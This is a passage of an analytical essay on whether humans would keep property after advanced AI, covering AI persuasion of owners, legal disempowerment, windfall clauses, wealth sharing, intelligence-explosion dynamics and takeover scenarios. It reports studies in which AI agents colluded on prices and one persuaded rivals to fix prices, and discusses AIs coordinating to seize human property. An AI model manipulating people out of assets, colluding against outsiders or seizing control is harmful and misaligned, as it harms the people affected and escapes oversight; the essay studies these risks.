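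Suppose the land under Ruth's house would rent for $300,000 a year as a site for servers, and the law taxes all landowners at the full rental value. An AI that owned the land and earned $500,000 a year from it would keep $200,000 after the tax. Ruth owes the same $300,000 but earns nothing from the land. She can't sell it for much either, because the buyer would have to pay the tax.

The rule is clear, public and the same for everyone, so it satisfies most accounts of the rule of law. Much of Assadi's argument also doesn't apply to it, because productive AIs can afford the tax and have little reason to fear it as a precedent. Obsolete AIs living on their savings might fear it, though, and side with Ruth. Another commenter similarly argued that a group that taxed others out of existence might later have the same done to it, and suggested that humans could keep up by owning index funds, which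 grow with the economy. That may work for people with large portfolios, but ten shares probably wouldn't cover Ruth's tax bill.

AIs could also persuade people to give up their property. *On Owning Galaxies* predicts that an advanced AI could get people to sign away everything they own in a legally binding way. *Dos Capital*, an essay on AI and inequality, lists the unstated assumptions behind forecasts that wise investors will end up owning galaxies. One is that people will keep making basically rational investment decisions even though AIs are far smarter than they are.

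Kulveit compares humans in this position to five-year-olds. A child has preferences, but adults can usually change them, sometimes by manipulating the child but often just by pointing out consequences or offering new experiences. Adults also know much more about the world, so they could easily exploit a child in a trade. The law therefore limits what children can agree to and what adults can do to influence them. Kulveit suggests that humans may need similar protection from AIs, though he isn't sure it would work.

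Suppose an AI offers Ruth a lifetime of excellent companionship in exchange for her shares and everything else she owns. The law could impose a waiting period, require independent advice or forbid people to sell their last assets. But a law that stopped her from accepting a bad deal for her shares could also stop her from selling them when she needed the money.

Another problem with the comparison with children is that the adults who write and enforce the laws protecting them are at least as capable as the people they restrain. Human officials protecting Ruth from a superintelligence would be as outmatched as she is. They would need AIs they could trust to spot unfair deals, so protective law would again depend on alignment.

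AIs could also persuade people to give up property without offering anything in return. Kulveit and colleagues point out that ideas have so far needed people to spread them, so an idea that did its followers too much harm would die out with them. AIs could create and spread ideas without that limit. They could also test what persuades people much faster than advertisers can. Ruth might come to believe that humans ought not to own AI companies and give her shares away. Courts can cancel a gift obtained through undue influence, but undue influence would be hard to prove if AIs had shaped the beliefs of nearly everyone, including the judge.

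### AIs as subjects, users and makers of law

Kolt's *Superintelligence and Law* examines what happens to the legal system as AI agents take part in it. He describes them as subjects of law, whose actions can break it; consumers of law, which use contracts and courts; and producers and enforcers of law.

The first role makes it harder for courts to punish an AI agent. A court could in principle confiscate the agent's assets, cancel its registration or order its deletion. But developers may not want to build in penalties that cost them business, and nobody may be able to disable an agent that is more capable than humans. Even if someone could, the threat of punishment might not influence the agent, because its motives may be unlike a person's or a company's. Kolt therefore turns to the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who thought that people in a working legal system treat rules as standards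 for their own conduct. Kolt considers it an open question whether anyone can build an AI that does the same.

Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, is more pessimistic. When a company copies songs from the internet to train an AI, a court can decide whether the copying is legal. But Veitch argues that what the trained system does on its own is neither legal nor illegal, because the system isn't a legal person and punishment doesn't motivate it. He calls this "a-legality" and thinks authoritarian states are just as exposed to it as democracies. He is probably right that many sanctions would fail. But a legislature can fill this gap in the law by giving AI agents duties or by making companies legally responsible for whatever their agents do.

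As consumers of law, AI agents would bring disputes to court. They can't currently sue in their own names, but Kolt notes that websites already let them hire people, who might help them get around this restriction. If agents made billions of contracts and could prepare a lawsuit for a few cents, human judges could not keep up, and courts would be under pressure to let AIs decide cases.

AIs have begun to help make law. In 2023 a Brazilian city passed a law about water meters that ChatGPT had written. The United Arab Emirates plans to use AI to draft laws nationally, and some US federal judges have used it to research cases and draft opinions. Kolt worries that AIs in different institutions may all run on a few models. A legislature's AI could then write a mistake into a statute, and a court's AI could miss it because it runs on the same model.

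An AI that drafts laws may also have a stake in them. For example, it might write lenient cryptocurrency rules so that AIs could trade more freely. Kolt's real example is Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which lists several Claude models as contributors and says they wrote first drafts in many cases. Anthropic's employees could reject those drafts, so this is far from an AI making its own law. But people would have much less control if they relied on drafts they had no time to check.

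Very capable AIs could also produce law that people cannot use. They might change rules faster than people could learn them, justify judgments with reasoning no human could follow, or require precautions that only another AI could take. Rules that adapted to each case in real time would lack the generality and publicity that law is supposed to have.

AI enforcement could make law too strong. Police and tax inspectors now catch only some offences, which leaves people room to break an unjust law in protest. AIs that caught every offence would remove that room. They would also give enormous power to whoever decided which laws to enforce and against whom, and if humans lost control of the AIs, the AIs might make those decisions themselves.

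For Ruth, this could mean that an AI wrote the law behind her claim, keeps the record of her shares and decides her case if someone else claims them. She might win or lose without being able to tell whether the decision was fair. Kolt calls the general danger "legal disempowerment". Lawmakers could guard against it by requiring human votes on statutes, judgments that ordinary lawyers can read, and different models for drafting and judging. But these rules would slow the legal system, and a country that adopted them might lose business to one that let AIs settle disputes in seconds.

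### Whether law is irrelevant

Salib and Goldstein respond to the objection that AIs and humans will follow their own interests regardless of the law. One version comes from realists in international relations, who argue that states obey international law only when they want to, because no world government enforces it. Another draws on the legal scholar Robert Ellickson, who found that neighbours in close-knit communities settle most disputes through custom and reputation. If peaceful trade is as valuable as Salib and Goldstein say, perhaps AIs will get contract and property rights without any change in the law.

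They reply that the people who will deal with AIs don't live in anarchy. A judge is unlikely to ignore a statute and enforce an AI's contract, even if the judge can see that peace would benefit everyone. An AI company won't open a bank account for an obsolete system unless the law requires it to. They answer Ellickson with an argument much like Salib's point about reputation, that custom works poorly in a large economy full of strangers.

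Salib and Goldstein also think law matters even if it can't change anyone's interests, because granting AIs rights would signal that humans intend to trade. Similarly, a rule about which side of the road to drive on keeps drivers safe without changing what any of them wants.

This is a good answer while people still run the courts, companies and police. Salib and Goldstein accept that it doesn't help against an AI with nothing to gain from cooperation. They write that an AI could ignore the cost of a war only if its weapons were cheap, left the world's resources undamaged, and worked too fast for humans to destroy those resources out of spite. If such an AI also had no need of human work and no wish to obey the law or spare people, no statute or court could protect Ruth. Of the claims above, only this one rules out law entirely as a protection against AIs that already exist, and it doesn't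 weaken the case for a law against building them.

The other claims show that law alone isn't enough to protect people. The future Alexander describes depends on people being able to check what a company has really trained its AI to do. People also need trustworthy AI advisers to protect them from bad bargains, and they need to be voters whom the government can't ignore if they are to avoid ruinous taxes. A legislature could exempt people's homes from a land tax now, while it still depends on their votes and taxes, but it might not keep the exemption once AIs supplied most of its revenue.

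## The case for settling early who will own future wealth

One reason for Ruth to want her rights settled soon is that governments currently depend on voters. Christiano suggests another in a 2021 essay, that people need security while they work out what they want.

Christiano describes two people, Alice and Bob, who disagree about what the future should be like. They can deliberate, which means thinking, learning and talking until they know what they really want. But they also compete for money and power, and if Alice stops to think, Bob may overtake her. They could agree to stop competing for a while, but then they would have to halt any economic development that might give one of them an advantage later. Christiano prefers to "decouple" deliberation from competition. Alice and Bob would each leave the competition to an aligned AI that makes money, protects its owner and waits for instructions.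 Alice could then take ten years to make up her mind without falling behind.

Decoupling probably requires both parts of Christiano's typical case: secure property rights and a high quality of life for everyone. If Bob could seize whatever Alice's AI earned, she would have to go back to competing. Ruth's neighbour, who owns no shares and may soon lose his wages, can't spend years reflecting on the future if he doesn't know how he will pay the rent.

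Christiano expected any version of decoupling to benefit some people at others' expense. A pause in competition would lower the value of AI and weapons, so whoever had the most of them would lose the most. Limits on persuasion would hurt people who can afford a lot of advertising, or whose views sound best in a shouting match. He thought such people might use their advantages, while they still had them, to prevent decoupling.

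### A bargain before anyone knows the winner

Alice or Bob may also become vastly more powerful than the other before they have agreed on anything, because they talk at a comfortable human pace while their AIs compete at full speed. Christiano says both would have preferred to promise to respect each other earlier, when neither knew who would win.

Suppose Alice and Bob have equal chances of winning 100 units of wealth, and the loser gets nothing. Each values wealth by its square root, so extra wealth matters less the more they already have. Winning is worth 10 and losing is worth 0, so competing is worth 5 on average. If they agree to split the wealth equally, each gets 50 units, which is worth about 7.1, so both prefer the split. But once Alice has won, sharing would reduce her value from 10 to about 7.1, so she no longer has that reason to share.

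Alice and Bob don't need to be completely ignorant of who will win. If Alice's chance of winning is p, competing is worth 10p to her, so she will accept any share above 100p². The same formula with Bob's chance gives the least he will accept.

| Alice's chance of winning | Least Alice accepts | Least Bob accepts | Most Bob can hope for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25 | 25 | 75 |
| 80% | 64 | 4 | 36 |
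| 95% | about 90 | 0.25 | about 10 |
| 100% | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Alice and Bob can make a deal until the result is certain, but Bob's prospects get worse as Alice pulls ahead. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) applies similar reasoning to the United States and China. It argues that the US should prefer 80% of a very large pie to an 80% chance of the whole pie and a 20% chance of nothing, so it is in the US's interest to promise to share power and benefits. With the square roots above, the certain 80% is worth 8.9 to the US and the gamble is worth 8. For China, the deal is worth 4.5 and the gamble is worth 2.

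This argument depends heavily on the square root, which makes each extra unit worth less than the last. Someone who wants as many galaxies as possible, for a religion or a cause, might value the second fifty units as much as the first. That person would be indifferent between an equal split and an even gamble for everything, and would need some other reason to agree to the split, such as avoiding the damage a fight would do.

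Christiano had some admittedly weird ideas for people who wait too long to settle ownership. Alice and Bob could agree not to find out who was winning until they had a better agreement. Or the winner could later divide the wealth according to a careful prediction of what the two would have agreed to before knowing who would win. Like every proposal below, these only help if the winner keeps the promise.

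### Cash, shares or control of the machines

In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026), both of the research organisation Epoch AI, arrange the main proposals for sharing wealth by how much control over capital each gives people. Capital here means the machines, buildings and other assets that would produce most income once AI did most of the work. They leave aside how governments would raise the money.

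Charity from the owners of the robots is at the bottom of the scale. With a universal basic income, Ruth's neighbour would get cash from the government, but he could influence the machines only by voting for politicians who tax and regulate their owners. A sovereign wealth fund, an investment fund owned by a state, gives citizens a bit more, because the state can vote as a shareholder and still receives dividends if a company it invests in moves abroad. Alaska's fund pays its residents directly, while Norway's helps pay for public services.

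Under universal basic capital, the neighbour would own shares himself and receive the dividends without going through the state. The law might stop him from selling all of them. At the top of the scale, each citizen would own particular pieces of equipment, each fitted with a device that could shut it down or even destroy it. People could then halt production, as workers do now when they strike. Trammell and Ho concede that this may sound cartoonish and could be extremely dangerous, but they include it to show what really secure control would involve.

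People want control because they doubt the payments will last once nobody needs workers. Trammell and Ho think this doubt may be too fatalistic. Rich countries already support many people whose labour has little market value, especially the elderly. But this precedent is weaker if nobody has a job, since workers' reasons for protecting pensioners would no longer apply.

Even if control is valuable, a government could hand out cash and let people buy shares with it. Trammell and Ho answer that many people might save too little, and that large investors can get into deals closed to small ones. They also suggest that wide ownership protects people other than the owners, because a few rich people with armies of drones would endanger everybody. This is probably the best argument for giving people shares instead of cash, but it depends on which shares they get. If every American received Anthropic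 shares of the kind Ruth bought, the founders would still have a majority of the votes on most matters.

### A promise to give away enormous profits

AI companies could also promise to give away part of their future profits. *The Windfall Clause* (O’Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes a voluntary but binding contract that would cost a company almost nothing unless its profits became larger than any company has ever earned. In the paper's illustrative version, a company gives none of its profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% of those between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of those between 1% and 10%, and 50% of anything above that. Apple's profits in 2018 were about 0.06% of world output, so it would have owed nothing.

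Suppose a company makes $5 trillion in profit in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. It would owe nothing on the first $268 billion, 1% of the next $2.41 trillion and 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion. The total is $488 billion, just under a tenth of its profits. Shared among ten billion people, that would be about $49 each, which would do a lot of good in the poorest countries but wouldn't replace anyone's wages in a rich one. A company whose profits equaled half of world output would owe about $5,800 per person.

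The proposal depends on companies signing early. O'Keefe and his co-authors argue that American law lets directors sign despite their duty to the company, because profits large enough to trigger big payments are so unlikely that the promise costs little on average. The company might also find it easier to hire idealistic researchers and face less risk of expropriation. O'Keefe and colleagues also think that people will negotiate better while economic circumstances are "calm" than after some have become much richer and others resent it. The small payments due on profits below 1% of world output have a legal purpose too, because a company that has been making them will find it hard to claim later that it never meant to be bound.

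In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) added a windfall clause to a model of companies racing to build powerful AI. The companies gained from joining in a wide range of scenarios, joined more often when the race was more dangerous, and rarely wanted to leave after learning each other's capabilities. The last result is encouraging, because a company's reasons for sharing weaken as it learns that it is ahead. But a company that is ahead hasn't yet won, and the temptation to break the contract would be greatest after winning, when the company had the money and the first large payment was due.

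### Shares for the whole world

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) proposes that people buy shares in AI companies instead of waiting for donations. He describes a publicly traded company, probably American, open to shareholders from everywhere, including rival governments. One country might hold up to about 20% of the shares. The US government would still regulate the company's products, but it would promise not to nationalise the company, impose confiscatory taxes or force foreigners to sell. The company could put data centres in several countries, so that other governments could seize some of them if the US broke these promises.

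Bostrom wants to use people's self-interest to protect property. Any government would be tempted to seize a company that had huge profits and few employees and that the public blamed for mass unemployment. If politicians, investors and foreign states all owned part of the company, many powerful people would lose from a seizure. He also hopes that rivals who can share in the profits will be less desperate to win the race. Anthropic's sale of shares to the public was a step toward this broader ownership, though without the government promises.

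He compares the result with nationalisation using the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. Share ownership worldwide has a Gini of perhaps 0.90 to 0.92. If the US nationalised AI and gave all Americans an equal stake, the figure would be about 0.96, because Americans are 4.2% of the world's population.

This is a fair point against calling nationalisation the inclusive choice. But it wouldn't persuade Ruth's neighbour, who would get an equal stake under nationalisation and nothing under open investment unless he had savings. Bostrom suggests that governments and charities could buy shares for people too poor to do so. He also presents the model as a way to reach superintelligence without much conflict, after which people may need to rethink governance altogether.

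### Resources in space

Most of the property that AI could make valuable has no owner yet. The sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth. Forethought, a research organisation, warns that a country or company that grabbed resources in the solar system could outgrow all the others without attacking anyone.

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars countries from claiming sovereignty over the Moon or other celestial bodies, but it is unclear which private uses of space resources would violate it. For example, a company might mine an asteroid and sell the metal without any government claiming the asteroid. The US takes a very permissive view of private extraction. Pirate Wires' *Dominion*, an opinion piece, calls the treaty's principle of universal ownership "space communism" and suggests that it may be why there is still nothing up there.

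*What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* calls the danger "seizers keepers". It suggests either getting countries to agree that such grabs are clearly illegal under the treaty, or designing a better system for allocating resources in case the treaty breaks down. Forethought mostly wants delay. For instance, a rule could require international approval for large claims once the space economy reached 1% of the size of Earth's. A clause in a new treaty could also make any claim outside the solar system conditional on international agreement. This clause might meet little resistance now, since the relevant officials think rapid expansion into space is extremely unlikely in the next few decades. But their lack of interest also means that hardly anyone is discussing the larger question of who should get what.

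Humanity might lose very little by waiting to settle space. Christiano estimated that each year of delay loses about a billionth of the value. But whoever would have arrived first could lose a lot from even a short delay.

If a colony in another star system started stealing from its neighbours, nobody from Earth could get there in time to do much about it. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* proposes that every probe leaving the solar system carry a superintelligent guard to enforce property rights and prevent other disasters. People would have to settle the guard's rules before launch, which could be a reason to delay it.

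### Whether secure property would make inequality permanent

Trammell and Patel (2025) argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that if all these rights hold, the families that are rich when AGI arrives will probably remain the richest forever unless governments redistribute a lot. The essay takes its title from a book by the economist Thomas Piketty, who argued that inequality tends to grow without limit because the rich save more and earn higher returns.

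Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past. A worker can use only so many hammers, so as the rich bought more of them, each hammer earned less and wages rose. Robots that need no workers would end this pattern. Each additional robot would keep adding to output, wages would stop catching up, and the share of income going to the owners of capital would approach 100%. The richest 1% of American households own 54% of the publicly traded shares that households hold, and the poorest half own 1%. Many poorer families own only a house, which is of little use in building robots.

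Suppose one family has ten times as much wealth as another and earns 8% a year because it can invest in private companies, while the poorer family earns 5%. If both reinvest everything, then after 50 years the poorer family is more than eleven times as rich as it was, but the richer family has about 41 times as much as the poorer one. The gap has widened without anyone stealing anything. In the past, a talented child from the poorer family might have closed it by working.

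Rudolf Laine's essay on why capital will matter more after AGI explains why that child might no longer succeed. Money is surprisingly bad at buying talent today. Blue Origin started two years before SpaceX and had much more money for most of its history, yet SpaceX easily beat it. But anyone who can pay for the chips can have copies of an AI researcher. Laine thinks large reductions in inequality have historically come from war, revolution, state collapse and plague, and hardly ever from deliberate policy. He doesn't expect mass poverty. In his best case, the world resembles a much richer and more unequal Norway, where everyone lives well but almost nobody without inherited wealth can change anything.

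In Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht disputes the extreme version, in which labour's share of income falls to zero. For that to happen, either machines must replace people perfectly in every task, or returns must stay high enough to attract more saving forever, however much capital already exists. A shortage of land or energy could prevent this, and so could progress itself, because investors who expect next year's chips to make this year's obsolete will demand higher returns. Capital's share might therefore stop at 60% or 70%, and until then a tax on capital would reduce investment and hurt workers.

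Albrecht is right that capital's share can rise without reaching 100%. But in developed countries it has historically been between 20% and 40%, so a share of 70%, with ownership as concentrated as it is now, would still be a huge change. His objection is stronger against the claim that the richest will end up owning almost everything than against the case for planning.

Another reply is that the gap wouldn't matter. In *Dos Capital*, Mowshowitz says he would gladly accept a thousand times his present wealth and an end to ageing, even if other people owned galaxies. Small donations could also do a lot for everyone else. Bostrom calculates that one person with 1,000 galaxies could donate 0.1% of them and give every living human ten solar systems. Scott Alexander, in *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, points out that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has already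 pledged a tenth of his wealth to charity.

These replies are good if people only want to be comfortable, but they don't address Laine's worry about who can still influence the world. Mowshowitz agrees that extreme wealth is dangerous when it turns into power. In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, which also responds to Trammell and Patel, Ben Thompson finds it odd to assume that AI would become so capable and still leave the property law of 2025 in place.

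Trammell and Patel's remedy is a steep tax on large fortunes, which nearly every country would have to adopt. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries and puts all new money into the second after the first raises its tax. At a 5% return, the second country would have twice as much of the investor's capital as the first after around a decade. At a 100% return, which robots building robots might earn, this would take a year at most. A tax on land and other natural resources would be harder to escape, but these earn only about 5% of world income.

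The remedy may also conflict with the promises that would make property secure. Bostrom wants governments to rule out confiscatory taxes on AI companies, while *Capital in the 22nd Century* calls for taxes high enough to stop the largest fortunes from growing faster than the rest. A tax on shareholders might be compatible with both, but they could easily call it confiscation. An early settlement would therefore have to specify future tax rates as well as who owns what, and the tax rates would probably be harder to agree on.

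### Reasons not to settle too early

People negotiating now might divide up the wrong things. Andrew Cote, quoted in *Dos Capital*, compares confident forecasts about robots and space to a prediction in 1850 that any nation without huge coal reserves would be desperately poor in two hundred years. Robin Hanson replies that we know far more physics than people did then, including roughly where the useful energy is. Even if he is right, we could still not know what a fair share would be when some claimants may be AIs. Christiano thought it would be hard to understand the situation well enough to divide up space directly, and easier to agree on a process for deciding later.

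Forethought proposes giving new laws and institutions an expiry date. Thomas Jefferson thought every law should lapse after 19 years, because the earth belongs to the living. A more recent example is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network. Its members began with interim agreements, started renegotiating them after five years and had permanent ones four years later. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the US to join.

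Temporary terms work better for a satellite network than for the bargain between Alice and Bob. If their equal split expires after twenty years and Alice has won by then, she has no reason to renew it. An expiry date is safest for details, such as how to divide a particular asteroid belt. The basic promise that nobody will end up with nothing has to remain in force after it becomes clear who has won.

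Present owners would also have a lot of influence over an early settlement. Founders, investors and the US government already know that they are ahead, so they are more like Alice with an 80% chance than Alice with an even chance. Bostrom deliberately offers powerful people a good deal, since they could block anything else. The forum post *contra the ai 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* criticises a hopeful scenario that shows where this could lead. In that scenario, the distribution of wealth before AGI turns into permanent property rights in space, some people buy up other people's galaxies, and there is a permanent underclass that is rich by today's standards. The author would be grateful for that future overall but doesn't want anyone to treat its permanent inequality as an acceptable default.

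Waiting won't necessarily help people without capital, because they will have even less to bargain with if AI takes over their jobs. They may do best to settle a guaranteed minimum early and leave ownership of the rest undecided for longer.

Christiano himself worried that secure property protects foolish people as well as wise ones. Competition normally takes resources away from someone who never thinks about how to use them, or from a community that keeps making the same mistakes. If property were perfectly secure, either could control a share of the universe forever. A commenter went further, suggesting that people may have learned to reason well only because societies that reasoned badly lost wars and fell behind. The commenter thought bad deliberation could easily destroy more than half of the future's potential value.

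Christiano guessed about 20%, and thought competition could prevent perhaps a quarter of that loss. He also saw little evidence that secure, comfortable societies permanently lose their ability to reason, and noted that many accounts of such decline involve violence or insecure property. He worried most that people might use AI to make a bad decision irreversible, so he leaned towards restricting some kinds of binding commitment. Under such a rule, Ruth could keep her shares for life, but she couldn't order an AI to manage them forever according to her present opinions.

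## Evidence on whether AIs would keep human property rights

An agreement about who owns the future helps Ruth only if the strongest parties still honor it when they no longer need her consent. People who expect AIs to respect human property mostly expect many AIs of mixed ability that struggle to coordinate. People who expect AIs to seize it mostly expect one dominant AI, or several that could easily agree to cut humans out. Both groups also cite history, often the same conquests.

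### One dominant AI or many

Assadi expects AIs to gain power gradually in an economy they share with people, while Yudkowsky thinks one AI may pull far ahead of everything else. Assadi thinks such an AI could arise through a software intelligence explosion, in which AIs improve AI software faster and faster without waiting for new chips.

Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, whose model Assadi uses, reduce much of the question to one number, r. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time the total research effort to date doubles. (More efficient software gets the same results from less computing.)

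Suppose AIs do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and doubling software efficiency lets those chips run twice as many AI researchers. Let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles each time total research effort doubles. The first doubling of effort takes 12 months, and the next requires twice as much work. If r is 2, the software is now four times as efficient, so four times as many researchers finish that work in 6 months. If r is 1, there are twice as many researchers, and they take 12 months. If r is 0.5, there are only 1.4 times as many, and they take 17 months.

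| r | Months for each of four doublings of effort | Gain in software efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12, 17, 24, 34 | 4 times in 87 months |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 16 times in 48 months |
| 2 | 12, 6, 3, 1.5 | 256 times in 22.5 months |

Each doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before, so progress accelerates when r is above 1. If r is 2, any number of doublings would fit into 24 months. Physical limits would eventually stop this, but one company might be far ahead of the others by then.

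The estimates of r are poor. Assadi most trusts the one based on the chess program Stockfish, because researchers had a continuous record of the changes its programmers made. It is also the lowest he considers for software. Others use proxies for research effort as indirect as the number of computer science degrees awarded in Britain. Outside software, r is below 1 for soybean yields and somewhere between 2.5 and 5 for semiconductors. The essay *the software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* also attributes the disagreement among experts to flawed data and models.

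Assadi thought it about as likely as not that r had recently been above 1 for AI. But he put the chance of an explosion at only 5% to 10%, because AI progress had relied on growing supplies of chips and data. In an explosion, the supply of chips would be fixed and AIs would have to make their own data. This might work for chess, but an AI can't learn new facts about geography just by thinking.

Assadi last edited that essay in January 2026, and there is now better evidence on how much AI speeds up AI research. The best of it comes from METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic has been improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. That estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks,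 and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, and is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

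In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much faster researchers must be working if AI capabilities are improving at twice the previous pace. She works at METR but took no part in the study. Capabilities depend on both software and training compute, so if software alone caused the doubling, it must be improving perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast. Software research needs both labour and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour must rise by the square of the software speedup, or 4 to 9 times. After allowing for good ideas becoming harder to find, she concludes that researchers work perhaps ten times as fast as they would without AI. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve times. If the acceleration compounds, she writes, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

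But a faster pace doesn't show that r is above 1. Even with r at 0.5, a sudden tenfold increase in research labour would speed up progress for a while. Progress would then slow again as each further doubling took more work. A year of data isn't enough to tell whether the acceleration will continue.

OpenAI has published its record of a different measure, pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts unseen text before its later training (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, find that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or seven times as fast. The forum user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, attributes the faster fall to a backlog of ordinary human research. On this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining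 for two years, and when it fixed the problem, it got the gains from two years of research at once. If gw is right, the improvement should slow when the backlog runs out. If the loss is still falling this fast at the end of 2027, the backlog will be a much less convincing explanation.

Assadi's premise about chips also looks a little weaker now, if METR is right that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration at Anthropic. An estimate of 5% to 10% is now probably too low, but a better one is hard to give because nobody has measured r with the supply of chips held fixed.

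The evidence on how close the leading companies are to each other favors Assadi. On the October 2026 index from Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 57. Google's best model scored 50, and the best open-weight model, meaning one that anyone can download now or will soon be able to, scored 46. No company's released models put it anywhere near the position of Yudkowsky's single AI.

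But a small gap between companies could grow quickly. If one company is two months behind another and software efficiency doubles every four months, the leader's software is 1.4 times as efficient. If efficiency doubles twice a month, the same two months make it 16 times as efficient. Having two companies also doesn't guarantee many AIs in the sense Assadi's argument requires. A million agents running on two models might behave like a million separate owners or like two, depending on whether the copies of each model share goals.

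The companies could try to keep their AIs close in capability. Pachocki proposes common limits, based on loss and other measurements, that each company would promise not to cross until it could understand and monitor its AIs well enough. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), writing as Anthropic's chief science officer, also wants to work on shared measures, but notes that loss leaves out everything a model learns in later training. Such limits are meant for safety, but they would also help preserve the balance between AIs that Assadi's case for property depends on. Assadi looks to other remedies for an AI that escaped this balance anyway, and on AXRP he liked the idea of punitive damages for companies that narrowly avoid an intelligence explosion.

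Yudkowsky's view becomes more likely if a company's progress speeds up again while its chip supply stays about level, and its lead grows with each new model. Assadi's view becomes more likely if competitors keep catching up within a few months even as everyone gets faster.

### Whether AIs could agree to leave humans out

Yudkowsky and Soares expect that if there are many AIs, they will respect each other's property but take humans' property. Assadi doubts that the AIs could organise this so easily, because even rational parties' deals can fail when one side has information the other lacks or when they can't trust each other's promises.

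Suppose two AIs, Alpha and Beta, have taken $100 million from humans and have to divide it. A fight would cost each of them $5 million. If the odds were even, each would expect $45 million from fighting, so both would prefer an equal split. But Alpha has secretly found a flaw in Beta's software that gives it an 80% chance of winning, which makes a fight worth $75 million to Alpha and only $15 million to Beta. If Beta knew this, it would accept $22 million. Alpha can't prove its strength without revealing the flaw, which Beta would then repair. So Beta offers half, and Alpha attacks because it expects more from fighting.

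Commitments between AIs can fail even when neither side is hiding anything. Suppose everyone knows that a new version of Alpha will arrive in six months and will be able to take whatever it wants. Alpha promises that its successor will keep to an equal split, but Beta can't enforce the promise, so it may prefer to fight now. Rapid progress makes this problem worse, so the same speed that makes AIs dangerous to human owners would also give AIs reason to distrust each other until one of them won.

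AIs may have ways around these problems that people lack. One suggestion is to show each other their code. Assadi replied that neural networks are opaque even to themselves, so reading one reveals less than reading an ordinary program. Daniel Filan suggested on AXRP that AIs could run accurate simulations of each other. Assadi agreed that this would be useful, since he would like to simulate a potential business partner in a thousand situations to see whether the partner would defraud him. He thought humans might be able to be simulated too, because a model trained on data about a person could stand in for that person.

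Filan also argued more generally that language let humans cooperate in ways that other animals can't, and that it would be a remarkable coincidence if humans already had every advance of that kind. Assadi mostly accepted this, but he expects some AIs to miss the next advance and still be useful. Those AIs would have reason to worry about a rule that lets the best cooperators rob everyone else. Assadi also cites Katja Grace's argument that ants could do useful jobs for people, such as cleaning pipes, and that we don't trade with them mainly because we can't talk to them. AIs can talk to us, which removes one obstacle to a bargain but doesn't give humans anything to offer.

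Experiments show that AI agents can cooperate, though not reliably. In *Playing Repeated Games with Large Language Models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had models play ten rounds of simple games. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4 never cooperated again with a partner that had defected once. It also did badly at a game in which two players want to meet but prefer different places, and the sensible solution is to take turns. Taking turns is a convention, so this is weak evidence that AIs don't find conventions automatically.

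Different models also behave differently. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) describes prisoner's dilemma tournaments in which models made nearly 32,000 decisions and gave written reasons for them. Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents, OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when it hurt them, and Anthropic's Claude was the quickest to forgive. Gemini nearly stopped cooperating when each round had a 75% chance of being the last, so an AI that reasoned like Gemini would probably not keep cooperating with humans who might soon have nothing to trade.

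Price-fixing is closer to the worry about property, because the colluding agents benefit at the expense of people outside the agreement. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested pairs of AI agents that set prices in a simulated market. The agents soon charged more than competitive prices, although nobody had told them to collude. In a 2026 simulation by the company Andon Labs, AI agents ran competing vending machines. Claude Opus 4.6, told to do whatever it took to make money, persuaded its three competitors to charge $2.50 for most items and $3 for water.

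So AIs from different companies can agree to take money from outsiders, and this doesn't seem to require exceptional skill at coordinating. But a cartel is much easier to form than a new property system. Its members can see each other's prices, and none has to worry that raising the price of water will lead to the seizure of its own machine. These were also small games, mostly with models that are now out of date.

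Nobody seems to have tested the disputed point directly. Researchers could give AI agents property in a simulated economy that also contains idle owners, some human and some obsolete AIs, and let the agents vote on whether to seize the idle owners' assets. Yudkowsky and Soares should predict that the agents would take from the humans, spare the obsolete AIs and keep lending to each other as before. Assadi should predict that the agents would vote against a seizure, or that lending would collapse after one. The fall in lending would roughly measure p, the chance that a seizure sets a precedent, on which the convention argument depends.

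How humans treat AIs may also affect whose property rights AIs respect. Assadi warns that giving AIs no rights would unite them against people. He cites Haiti, where enslaved people won their freedom and the country's first ruler ordered the killing of the remaining French in 1804.

### What happened to owners who could not defend themselves

Assadi argues that conquerors seldom took everything, and that the worst cases involved unusually large gaps in technology. His examples are mostly accurate, but several support his conclusion less strongly than he thinks.

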